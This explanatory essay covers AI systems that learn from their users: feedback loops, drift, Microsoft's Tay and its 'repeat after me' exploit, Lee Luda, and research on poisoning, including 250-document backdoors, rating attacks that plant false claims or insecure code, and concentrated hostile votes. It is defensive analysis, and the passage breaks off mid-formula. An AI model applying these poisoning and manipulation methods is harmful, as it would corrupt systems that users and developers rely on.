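# Why AI systems that learn from their users are hard to control

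## How a deployed system learns from its users

An AI system learns from its users when its behaviour after release depends on what they say, click or approve. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post for each viewer, have worked this way for many years. Some chatbots and coding assistants now do too. Their developers train them on conversations, score their answers by how people react, or give them stored notes about their users.

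In the older approach, a developer trains a language model on text and expert examples, tests it and releases it, and the model stays the same until a new one replaces it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that people's conversations with the model usually go unused. Training on these conversations can make the system better at what people want from it. But it also lets people the developer did not choose help train the system, which a month after release may differ from the one the developer tested.

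### The loop

A developer releases a version of the system, and users react to it by accepting a suggestion, rephrasing a question, complaining, or leaving. Logging software records these reactions, and the developer's code turns them into a training signal, which is information about which behaviour the system should repeat or avoid. Training on this signal adjusts the system. The developer then releases the new version, and users react to that one.

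Some notation will save words later. Let θ_t stand for version t of the system. For a neural network, θ_t is its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that largely fix how it responds. Let D(θ_t) be the data that users produce when they meet version t, and let R be the reward, a score that some kinds of training push the model to increase. One turn of the loop is then

θ_{t+1} = Update(θ_t, D(θ_t), R).

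D depends on θ_t, which complicates training because the model affects the data it is later trained on. In textbook machine learning, the data do not depend on the model. Photographs of cats, for example, do not change when a classifier gets better at recognizing them. But if a deployed assistant starts giving longer answers, users will ask different follow-up questions, and some will stay while others leave. Each round of data therefore partly reflects the previous round of training.

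### Feedback and what training does with it

Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately rate a response, for example with a thumbs-up. They give implicit feedback through ordinary use, such as a click, a return visit, or a complaint in the next message. The developer has to infer from these reactions what the user thought of the response, and they can be ambiguous. A user who rephrases a question may have found the answer poor or may have thought of a better question.

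*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to find such reactions in real conversations and sort the negative ones into rephrasings, corrections, complaints that offer no correction, and requests for clarification. Many applied only to the person who wrote them. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating their own preference, which doesn't show how to answer the next person who asks. A second model classified only 47.9% of the cases as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question.

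Developers have two main ways to get feedback into the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, it makes the model more likely to produce the example outputs it is shown, so it needs good answers to copy, such as code that a user has corrected. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score. The model tries responses, a reward function R scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be as crude as one for a thumbs-up and zero for a thumbs-down. However it is calculated, R is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants answers to do users good can't measure that directly, but can count how many users come back.

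### Four routes from users to behaviour

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways a system can retain what it learns into changes to its weights and memory stored outside them. A finer division helps with questions of control, because the methods differ in how quickly they take effect and whether the developer can review the change first.

The fastest way to change a model's weights is to update them continuously. Cursor, a coding tool renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), used live reactions from users to retrain its Composer model and could release a new version every five hours. Periodic retraining is slower and uses accumulated logs. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud had left in their files after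 accepting, changing or overriding its suggestions.

Stored memory does not change the model's weights. ChatGPT keeps notes on its users, and a June 2026 update let it revise those notes over time, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026). The last route is live public content, which a system reads when it answers. Grok, xAI's chatbot, can search posts on the social network X, so a post can change its answers later the same day.

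On the two weight-changing routes, the developer can test θ_{t+1} before it replaces θ_t and can hold it back. Memory and live content don't give the developer this chance, because θ_t never changes and there is no new version to release. They can also work from very little information. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 study of agents with frozen weights, gave its agents feedback only after each task had ended, and the weaker of its two grades of feedback was a single bit recording whether the result was right. The study likens that bit to a customer confirming that a problem has gone away.

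The routes also differ in how many people they affect. A change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model. A personal memory normally affects one person, and a public post affects anyone whose question brings it up.

### Why developers want it

Developers usually use simulation in place of learning from real users, and it works well for machines. A developer can build a copy of a programmer's computer, let a model write code in it and check whether the code runs, but the programmer is much harder to copy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, calls modelling the user the greatest difficulty in building such training environments. It says training on live use is attractive because it avoids this problem, since the environment and the people are real.

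Feedback from use also takes little extra work to collect, since the Tencent Cloud programmers were finishing their own code anyway. The training pipeline recorded the text before and after the cursor when each suggestion appeared, then used the code that ended up in between as the correct answer, which another model cut to a sensible length for a suggestion. After training, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and it was still rising as the amount of data grew. The method assumes that users are responsible for the outcome and will therefore correct mistakes. That is a fair assumption for programmers, because bad code tends to fail in front of them, but a weaker one for someone who asks a chatbot for medical reassurance and leaves satisfied.

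In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that users bring a deployed model a far wider variety of tasks and demands than any training environment can anticipate, and that more annotation or better simulation can never fully cover them.

Researchers have disputed whether users tell a model anything it could not have worked out alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having models repair faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. These figures are uncertain because an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers also planted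 errors in sound answers. In that test the judge and the annotators agreed well (0.81), and comments still raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So users do notice things that models miss, and small models gain the most from their comments.

### Training on the user's next message

A complaint in plain words is neither a score nor a model answer, and for a long time that made it hard to train on. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way round this. Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y and the user's reply o. The model wrote y having seen only x. The training code now shows the same model both x and o, as if it had known beforehand how the user would respond, and works out how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the old answer would have been. For the i-th token the training signal is

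A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. If a token looks less likely in hindsight, A_i is negative and training makes that token rarer. If it looks more likely, training makes it more common. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted one word. In hindsight the extra words look like a mistake, and those are the tokens that training pushes down. The technique goes by the name of self-distillation, because one model supplies both the teacher's probabilities and the pupil's.

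Training on about 14,000 real conversations produced consistent but mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Those conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. With an unfiltered sample of the same size, the two scores rose only to 50.7 and 84.5, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

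Adapting to one user was much faster. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, trained on replies from a user who liked short, casual answers. Its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. Another language model played the user, so the experiment measures how quickly the method can learn but provides little evidence of how real people teach. Nothing in the formula slows the model's learning when what users teach it is harmful. When a reply is unrelated to the answer, A_i is close to zero and the model barely changes. This is useful, but a hostile reply can still be relevant. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals".

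Online experiential learning, a method from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, uses a longer hint, which is a list of general lessons. Logs of the deployed model's work go back to the developer's servers, where the model reads them one after another and writes the list. The model is then trained to respond without the list as it does with it. The updated model goes back into service and collects new logs for the next round. No step uses R. Over successive rounds, the models got better at two text games, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and pushing a box to a target. No users took part. The feedback came from a game engine, which is much more dependable than people because it reports every move accurately and has no preferences.

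Neither method settles how widely a lesson should apply. Li and colleagues address this by splitting each user reply into pieces. Any valid answer to the original question must respect a factual correction, so the correction goes into the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy suits only some occasions, so a second set of added weights learns when such refinements fit. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem. However, the model does this sorting itself, and anything it misreads also goes into the training.

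### Three causes of drift

Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour, or in its fit to the world, that its developer did not intend. It has three causes, which need different remedies, although users experience all drift as the product getting worse or just odd.

A deployed system may learn from its users. In one experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 exchanges, and training soon reversed the model's style to match. The researchers wanted this change, but the same mechanism produces drift when the developer does not want it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small model that learns as it works improves and when it gets worse.

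A deployed system can also give wrong answers because the world has changed since it was trained. For example, a model may quote last year's tax threshold, which was correct when the model learned it. Keeping models current is its own research topic, and *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026) introduces a doctoral researcher who works on it with humans in the loop.

The remaining cause is how the developer updates the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same filtered conversations in two ways. Self-distillation raised its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while plain fine-tuning on the answers in the conversations lowered it to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written some of those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Plain fine-tuning trained the model to copy the answers, including ones users had objected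 to, and made no use of the objections.

A developer who keeps each checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, can often work out why the system's performance has changed. The developer can put a fixed list of questions to the old checkpoint, with memory empty and search switched off. If its answers are the same as before but are now wrong, the world has changed. If the new checkpoint answers differently, the developer can repeat the update without the users' data to see how much of the difference remains. This gets expensive when there is a new version every few hours. The causes can also be hard to separate, because a change in the world changes what people ask, and the system then learns from those questions.

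### The "learning software" argument

The idea that ordinary testing is inadequate for systems that learn from their users predates today's chatbots. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) set it out after Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, within a day of its launch in 2016.

The argument starts with how companies make ordinary software. Developers test the code in-house against a specification, which states what the program should do, and release it when the match is close enough. The released code does not change, so some group of people understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Trial releases to the public rely on the same understanding, because developers use it to find the cause of faults that outsiders report and then send out a patch.

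Learning software, which Miller and colleagues define as "any software that changes its program in response to its interactions", keeps changing while it runs, so tests done before release describe a program that will soon have changed. A typical system also contains a neural network, so probably no one on the team understands it as they would conventional software or can fix it quickly and precisely. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the software, not to a lack of skill. They conclude that developers should not have the confidence that testing ordinarily justifies, and should expect behaviour that nobody foresaw.

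This argument depends on two properties, opacity and change, and a system can have one without the other. A language model with frozen weights is as opaque as one that is still learning, and neither has a complete specification, because nobody can write down what a good answer to every question would be. But a test result for the frozen model still applies to the model in use. Learning adds change, which comes in steps when the system learns by updating its weights. Cursor's developers ran each new checkpoint through a set of tests before release, knowing that an update might turn out worse in ways they had not expected. Each θ_t stays fixed while it is in service, so it is too strong to say that the system "cannot be tested". However, the developer has hours to test it instead of months, and the tests may miss what matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a strong AI judge pairs of repaired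 answers to real users in which only one repair had dealt with the user's complaint. When the larger model had written the repairs, the judge preferred the right one 34% of the time. When a system learns through stored memory or live content, there is no step at which to test it, and the 2017 argument holds almost as it stands.

This problem is worst in what engineers call an open environment, where neither the inputs nor the users can be listed in advance. A chess program works in a closed environment. There are too many positions to write out, but the rules generate all of them, and an opponent can only make legal moves. A public chatbot may get any sentence from anybody. A frozen model will give some unforeseen answers as a result, but with a learning system, an unforeseen user may also change the answers that other people get. Testers can try to estimate D(θ_t) before release with hired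 or simulated users, but even a perfect sample of it would not be a sample of D(θ_{t+1}).

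## What happened to Microsoft's Tay and what it shows

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot with the manner of a 19-year-old American girl, built for users aged 18 to 24. Before its release, its developers planned "a lot of filtering", ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the post in which the research executive Peter Lee later apologized. Within a day of release, Tay was denying the Holocaust. It has since become the standard example of users corrupting an AI system by teaching it, although it is far from certain that Tay learned anything from them.

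### From launch to apology

Microsoft's stated aim for Tay was research on "conversational understanding". According to Lee's post, the company also wondered whether a chatbot like XiaoIce, which it already ran in China with some 40 million users, would captivate people in a radically different culture. Tay's website, quoted on launch day in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, gave anonymized public data as the main source of Tay's speech. The team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" this data, and a staff that included improvisational comedians had written additional material.

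Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on March 23, 2016. It soon had more than 50,000 Twitter followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed Tay, had expected trouble. "Tay is going to offend somebody," Cheng said in an interview for Bass's *Clippy's Back* (2016).

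Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) from threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section devoted largely to provoking respectable targets. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours the board's users abused Tay more or less at random, which amused them but, in Thomas's reading, did not poison it. At about 16:50 somebody discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later, and users of a similar board, 8chan, joined in.

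Tay signed off that night with a tweet about needing sleep. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), it had sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours since its first message, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the worst. In its first statement, which appears in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company explained, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In Lee's post, two days after the launch, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility, but did not identify the vulnerability.

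### Where the offensive tweets came from

Tay had several ways of producing an offensive tweet, and most of them required no learning at all.

The simplest way to make Tay post something offensive was to tell it to copy the words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces an exchange in which a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay did. Many of the most glaring examples follow this pattern. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer reports checking tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. Attackers then posted screenshots of Tay's half of the exchange alone. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so the proportion is hard to check.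 The Verge also searched Tay's tweets, and concluded only that many of the nastiest were copies.

The copying would matter more if Tay had kept users' dictated words and repeated them later. Thomas at first wrote that it had, but withdrew the claim the same day after searching for cases and finding none.

In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also theorized that Microsoft had borrowed scripted rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and forgotten to remove the one behind the command. Ottenheimer called this "scientific proof", which is much too strong. A published set of ALICE rules did include the phrase "repeat after me", but its scripted response was a refusal to play word games. When Thomas tried the phrase on a public version of ALICE, it replied with three dots, and only a different command, "repeat this", produced an echo.

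Tay also had a picture game, in which it could circle a face in a user's photograph and write a comment over it. Bass sent a selfie and got "hold on to that youth girl!" Somebody else sent a photograph of Hitler, and Tay commented on that too. Users could make a cheerful stock phrase offensive by choosing whose photograph to send. Merity (2016) points out in *TayAndYou* that the feature was easy to game because it had only a small number of phrases to draw on.

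Some of Tay's replies came from old text. Merity found that one apparently witty answer was a word-for-word copy of a response posted a month earlier, before Tay had spoken to the public. Engineers call this overfitting, which means that a model reproduces examples from its training data instead of learning general patterns. Merity argued that most of the replies that drew attention, whether witty or offensive, were near-copies, and that Tay was therefore "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". The duplicate is good evidence that Tay reused old text, but weaker evidence that the offensive tweets were copies, since Merity gave no count of them. If Merity is right, Microsoft's cleaning of the data had failed before any trolls began talking to Tay.

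Tay also gave replies that nobody had dictated. In the middle of an unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It called feminism a cult and a cancer, but also tweeted "i love feminism now". Thomas reads the Gervais tweet as a typical product of software that strings together words that occur near one another in a large body of text. The contradictions about feminism suggest that Tay was reusing many people's sentences rather than adopting anyone's opinions. But the tweets don't show whether people wrote those sentences before or after the launch.

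The best candidate for an example of Tay learning from a user appears in *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme. A user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, but admitted not really knowing. Tay soon tweeted the accusation as a flat statement. The changed wording suggests that Tay was not just repeating the message on command, and the order of events fits learning. But Tay may have built its reply from the message in front of it, as any chatbot does, without retaining it afterwards. The accusation could also have been in Tay's original data, since conspiracy theories about September 11 were common online long before 2016.

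### Did users teach Tay?

The popular account is that Tay learned its offensive remarks from Twitter users. BuzzFeed News describes racist remarks being "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process", though in many of its examples Tay was repeating what users dictated. Neff and Nagy (2016) also assume that Tay learned from Twitter users in *Talking to Bots*, a scholarly study of how people saw Tay's personality. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that security specialists use, lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, which means deliberately supplying data so that a system learns something its developer would reject. Its two sources for this are Lee's post, which never mentions training data, and a magazine article about the incident.

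The most specific claim comes from a later catalogue entry, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. According to the entry, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse, unprompted, to innocent users. A tweet that repeated one user's phrase to strangers who had typed nothing like it would show that Tay had retained the phrase. But the entry's description of the attack does not identify any such tweet, and Thomas had looked for one without success.

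Merity thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning, meaning that the model was not updated while in use. Merity guessed that Tay resembled an experimental Google model, which took the preceding messages as input and produced a reply one word at a time. Such a model can seem to learn during a conversation even though θ, in the notation of the previous section, stays fixed and only the input text varies. A user who fills a conversation with abuse is likely to get abuse back, but this doesn't affect the next user's conversation. Merity had no inside knowledge, however, and presented the design as speculation.

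Microsoft's own statements are weaker evidence than people usually suppose that Tay's chats with one user changed what it told others. Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," and most reports ended the quotation there. Walker (2016) includes the rest of her point, that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* records a similar promise on Tay's website, that more chat would make the experience "more personalized for you". Tay could do this by storing notes on each user. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, it kept track of a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, none of which would change what it told anyone else.

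In the post, Lee expressed hope that more interaction would make the AI "get better and better". This could mean that Tay learned live, but it could also mean that engineers would retrain it weeks later on its logs, since Microsoft had reserved the right to keep conversations for up to a year. Microsoft is plainest on an event page, where it describes Tay as a chatbot "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls". That line comes from a conference programme, not a technical account, but it would be an odd way for the company to describe a system that could not learn.

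Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, took a position between these. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described Tay as designed to put users' text into both private replies and public tweets by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". He did not think this process deserved to be called learning. The process would still have let users shape what Tay later told other people, even without changing any weights. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, likewise called it a search engine and not AI, but nobody can verify that.

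Microsoft never published Tay's design and described its training data no more precisely than as "public data". It also deleted many of the tweets, so outsiders have had to rely largely on what attackers and journalists chose to save. Outsiders don't know whether users' words entered any shared store, how soon Tay could have reused them, or what share of the offensive tweets each mechanism produced. Microsoft could have settled much of this by using new accounts to ask the launch and shutdown versions of Tay the same questions.

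Thomas quotes a developer who did have this kind of evidence about a different chatbot, which began making racist remarks a day or two after it was switched on. The developer used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asians to one vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved but still relapsed from time to time. So simple chatbots of that period could learn abuse from the people they talked to. The evidence on Tay shows that it copied text on command and reused some old text. It is plausible but unproven that Tay also learned from its users.

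### XiaoIce and Lee Luda

XiaoIce weakens the popular account as a general rule, because it learned from its users without causing a comparable scandal. Bass reports that it had been running for 18 months when Tay launched, and that its conversations averaged about 23 exchanges. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (2020), by four of its developers, Zhou, Gao, Li and Shum, describes how it worked. XiaoIce retrieved many of its replies from a database of paired messages and responses. The pairs at first came from conversations between people on the internet, then increasingly from XiaoIce's own chats, until about 70% of its responses were drawn from its past conversations. The developers filtered the database for inappropriate content, personal details and text that did not suit XiaoIce's character.

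The filter was not the only difference between XiaoIce and Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* stresses that XiaoIce operated on social media that were monitored and censored. People there had reasons unrelated to Microsoft to watch their language, which would have affected both the public text and the users' messages. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the developers' filter from that of state censorship. Although XiaoIce had 40 million users, they were a different population under different rules, which may be why its success in China was a poor guide to Twitter.

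Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, failed in another way. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it in January 2021 after it made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, among others. Some users had also tried to draw it into sexual conversations. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company for misusing personal data. The commission found that Scatter Lab had developed Luda using about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users of its other apps without their proper consent. Luda selected its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

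These people had been writing to partners and friends on KakaoTalk, a private messaging service, and did not know that a chatbot would reuse their messages. Luda repeated their words to strangers without anyone having to attack it. Merity suspected that Tay had also repeated things people wrote before its release, but Luda did so on a large scale. Moderating new users' messages would have done little to prevent this. The data also created a harm absent from the Tay affair, because repeating private messages can be damaging even when they are polite.

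### Should Microsoft have expected it?

Critics thought the attack was easy to foresee. Twitter had a long history of harassment, and *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) describes how outsiders got a Coca-Cola bot to post lines from *Mein Kampf* in 2015. The game designer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, argued that developers have failed if they do not ask how their product could hurt someone. Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, held Microsoft responsible in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), arguing that a bot that people can teach to be racist has "a design flaw".

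Miller and colleagues went further, arguing that a developer who cannot predict the particular failure should still plan for one. They regarded human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the professional minimum, and believed it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. That would be true only if the monitors approved tweets before they went out, which was feasible even at Tay's speed. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each tweet could clear twelve a minute, so nine reviewers working at once could have kept up with the average rate. Microsoft could also have made Tay tweet more slowly.

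They also objected to the experiment itself. They thought a university ethics board would probably have refused it and that Microsoft should have recruited volunteers and controlled what those volunteers could say to Tay. They doubted that the company deserved much credit for shutting Tay down quickly, since it was unclear whether Microsoft had reacted to the tweets or to the outcry about them.

Lee replied that no developer can "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that doing AI well means trying it with many people, often in public. Cheng admitted that the team had probably concentrated too much on the technical challenges when many of the problems were social. Lee's argument has some merit, because Microsoft had tested Tay with user studies and stress tests, yet strangers on a message board found the weakness within hours.

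However, the argument is a weak defence of this particular release. It was foreseeable that people would abuse a command that makes a chatbot repeat anything. Thomas put it down to poor routine quality control, and a tester who knew about the feature could have quickly seen the danger. A company can also test a chatbot on the public without publishing every result. Microsoft launched a successor, Zo, in December 2016 only on Kik, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Go With Zo* (2016). Zo could still meet real users there, but without Twitter's audience.

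### Lessons that do not depend on how Tay learned

Microsoft's filters seem to have covered some of the ways Tay could produce an offensive tweet but not others. Tay had prepared answers on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold, and Thomas found another on Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. These answers didn't help when a user dictated the words. A check on the finished tweet would have applied whether the text was dictated, came from old training data or was newly learned. It would also have applied to failures with other causes, such as the antisemitic posts that Grok produced in July 2025 after a change to its instructions. A check on the text alone will still miss some offensive tweets, because a harmless caption can be offensive over a particular photograph, so the check has to include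 the picture.

User studies mostly sample people who want the product to work, even when the participants are diverse. The attackers on 4chan wanted Tay to fail, and once one of them discovered the command and shared it, everyone reading the board had it within minutes. A developer who estimates the risk from the share of hostile users in a trial will underestimate it, because one success in a thousand attempts is enough if others can copy it.

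A system can also learn without speaking in public. Miller and colleagues pointed to Candid, a social media app whose software learned to score users' posts as positive or negative and held back the worst. The software learned from conversation, much as Tay was meant to, but published nothing of its own. A mistake therefore affected one person's post, and that person could be given a way to appeal. Hammond mentioned a similar approach for chatbots, which would keep newly learned material out of public tweets.

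Hammond also wanted Tay to name its source whenever it used a newly learned "fact" in public, hoping to shame whoever had supplied it. Shame may not work on anonymous users who are competing to be offensive. But naming sources would have required a record linking each output to the rule, training text or user message behind it, and Microsoft could have used that record to find which part of Tay to repair. It needed to know this because a word filter is the wrong fix for a forgotten command, and removing the command leaves poisoned data in place.

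## How a small group of hostile users can steer what a system learns

Whether or not Twitter users taught Tay anything, later experiments have shown that people with no special access can change a language model's answers to everyone else. They need less data than one might expect. Honest feedback protects a system mainly when it covers the same subject as the hostile feedback, and many subjects get little honest feedback.

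### Why 1% can be a majority

Suppose a chatbot collects a million ratings in a month, and 1% of them, or 10,000, come from a group that wants it to recommend a useless remedy for a rare illness. Honest users leave 2,000 ratings on that illness. If the group spread its ratings over all subjects as honest users do, about 20 would concern the illness, and they would make little difference. But the group puts all 10,000 on the illness, where they make up 83% of the ratings. Even 2,001, about 0.2% of the month's total, would have given it a majority there.

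If a topic gets m hostile ratings and h honest ones, the attackers' share is m/(m + h). This share doesn't depend on the total number of ratings across all topics, so a service that grows tenfold is safer only on topics where h grows too. However, a share of 83% doesn't mean that the chatbot will recommend the remedy 83% of the time, and honest ratings on other medical questions may make it more careful about this one.

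*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) shows how well honest feedback can dilute hostile feedback when all of it bears on one question. In the paper, a system learns from K comparisons, of which an attacker has reversed at most C. The upper limit on the system's total loss has one part that grows with the square root of K and another that grows in proportion to C. If C is fixed, the limit on the average loss per comparison therefore shrinks as K grows. This helps less with the rare illness, because the system never collects many honest comparisons about it.

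A small number of votes can change a public leaderboard if they are concentrated on one model. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who could usually tell which model had written an answer, and who voted only when the target model came up. In the simulation, 696 votes lifted one model from second place to first, on a site that had collected millions. But the attacker needed about 45,000 comparisons to get those 696 chances to vote, and the site's operators knew of no real attempt.

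### Poisoned documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share comes from an experiment with poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In this case, a phrase made the model produce gibberish.

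A hundred poisoned documents were too few to install a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a small model and 0.00016% for a large one. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them. The number of poisoned examples was also what mattered most when a backdoor was added during fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

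The attacker in this study could write whole documents and was certain that they would reach the training set. Someone who posts text on the public web can't be certain that it will be used for training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and they did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models get before release.

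### Ratings that plant false claims

A chatbot's user normally controls only the prompt and the rating, because the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker only these two controls. The attacker worded prompts so that the model sometimes stated a false claim, and gave a thumbs-up whenever it did. Training on these ratings made the model more likely to choose the claim when asked about the subject in an ordinary way.

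In the standard set-up, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. One false claim was that an imaginary animal, the wag, exists. When the model had to choose between two statements, it picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% when there were a hundred clean examples for every poisoned one. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the attack.

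The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amounts of poisoned data, the model went back to its old answers about the wag and the financial news. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. With a different training method, the attack achieved 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, which overstates the similarity.

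The exception was code, where 60% of the model's programs left out a basic security check after the standard attack. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often, whereas the wag was new to it. Coding assistants that learn from ratings may therefore be easier to corrupt than the results on false facts suggest.

Theoretical results differ on how many false ratings an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed collection may need many of them to mislead a model. It also cites a newer attack that reverses a small, carefully chosen set of existing comparisons.

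Users have more influence when the system also trains on their written replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method of training on the user's next message pushes the model towards whatever that user wants, even if that user is hostile.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean training data made poisoned data take effect. Developers tend to assume that clean data can't make poison stronger. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy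 answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

The researchers' explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training could link German to either one. It mostly links German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden German influence, so only the name is left to explain it. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the trait that the copy picks up is

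L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

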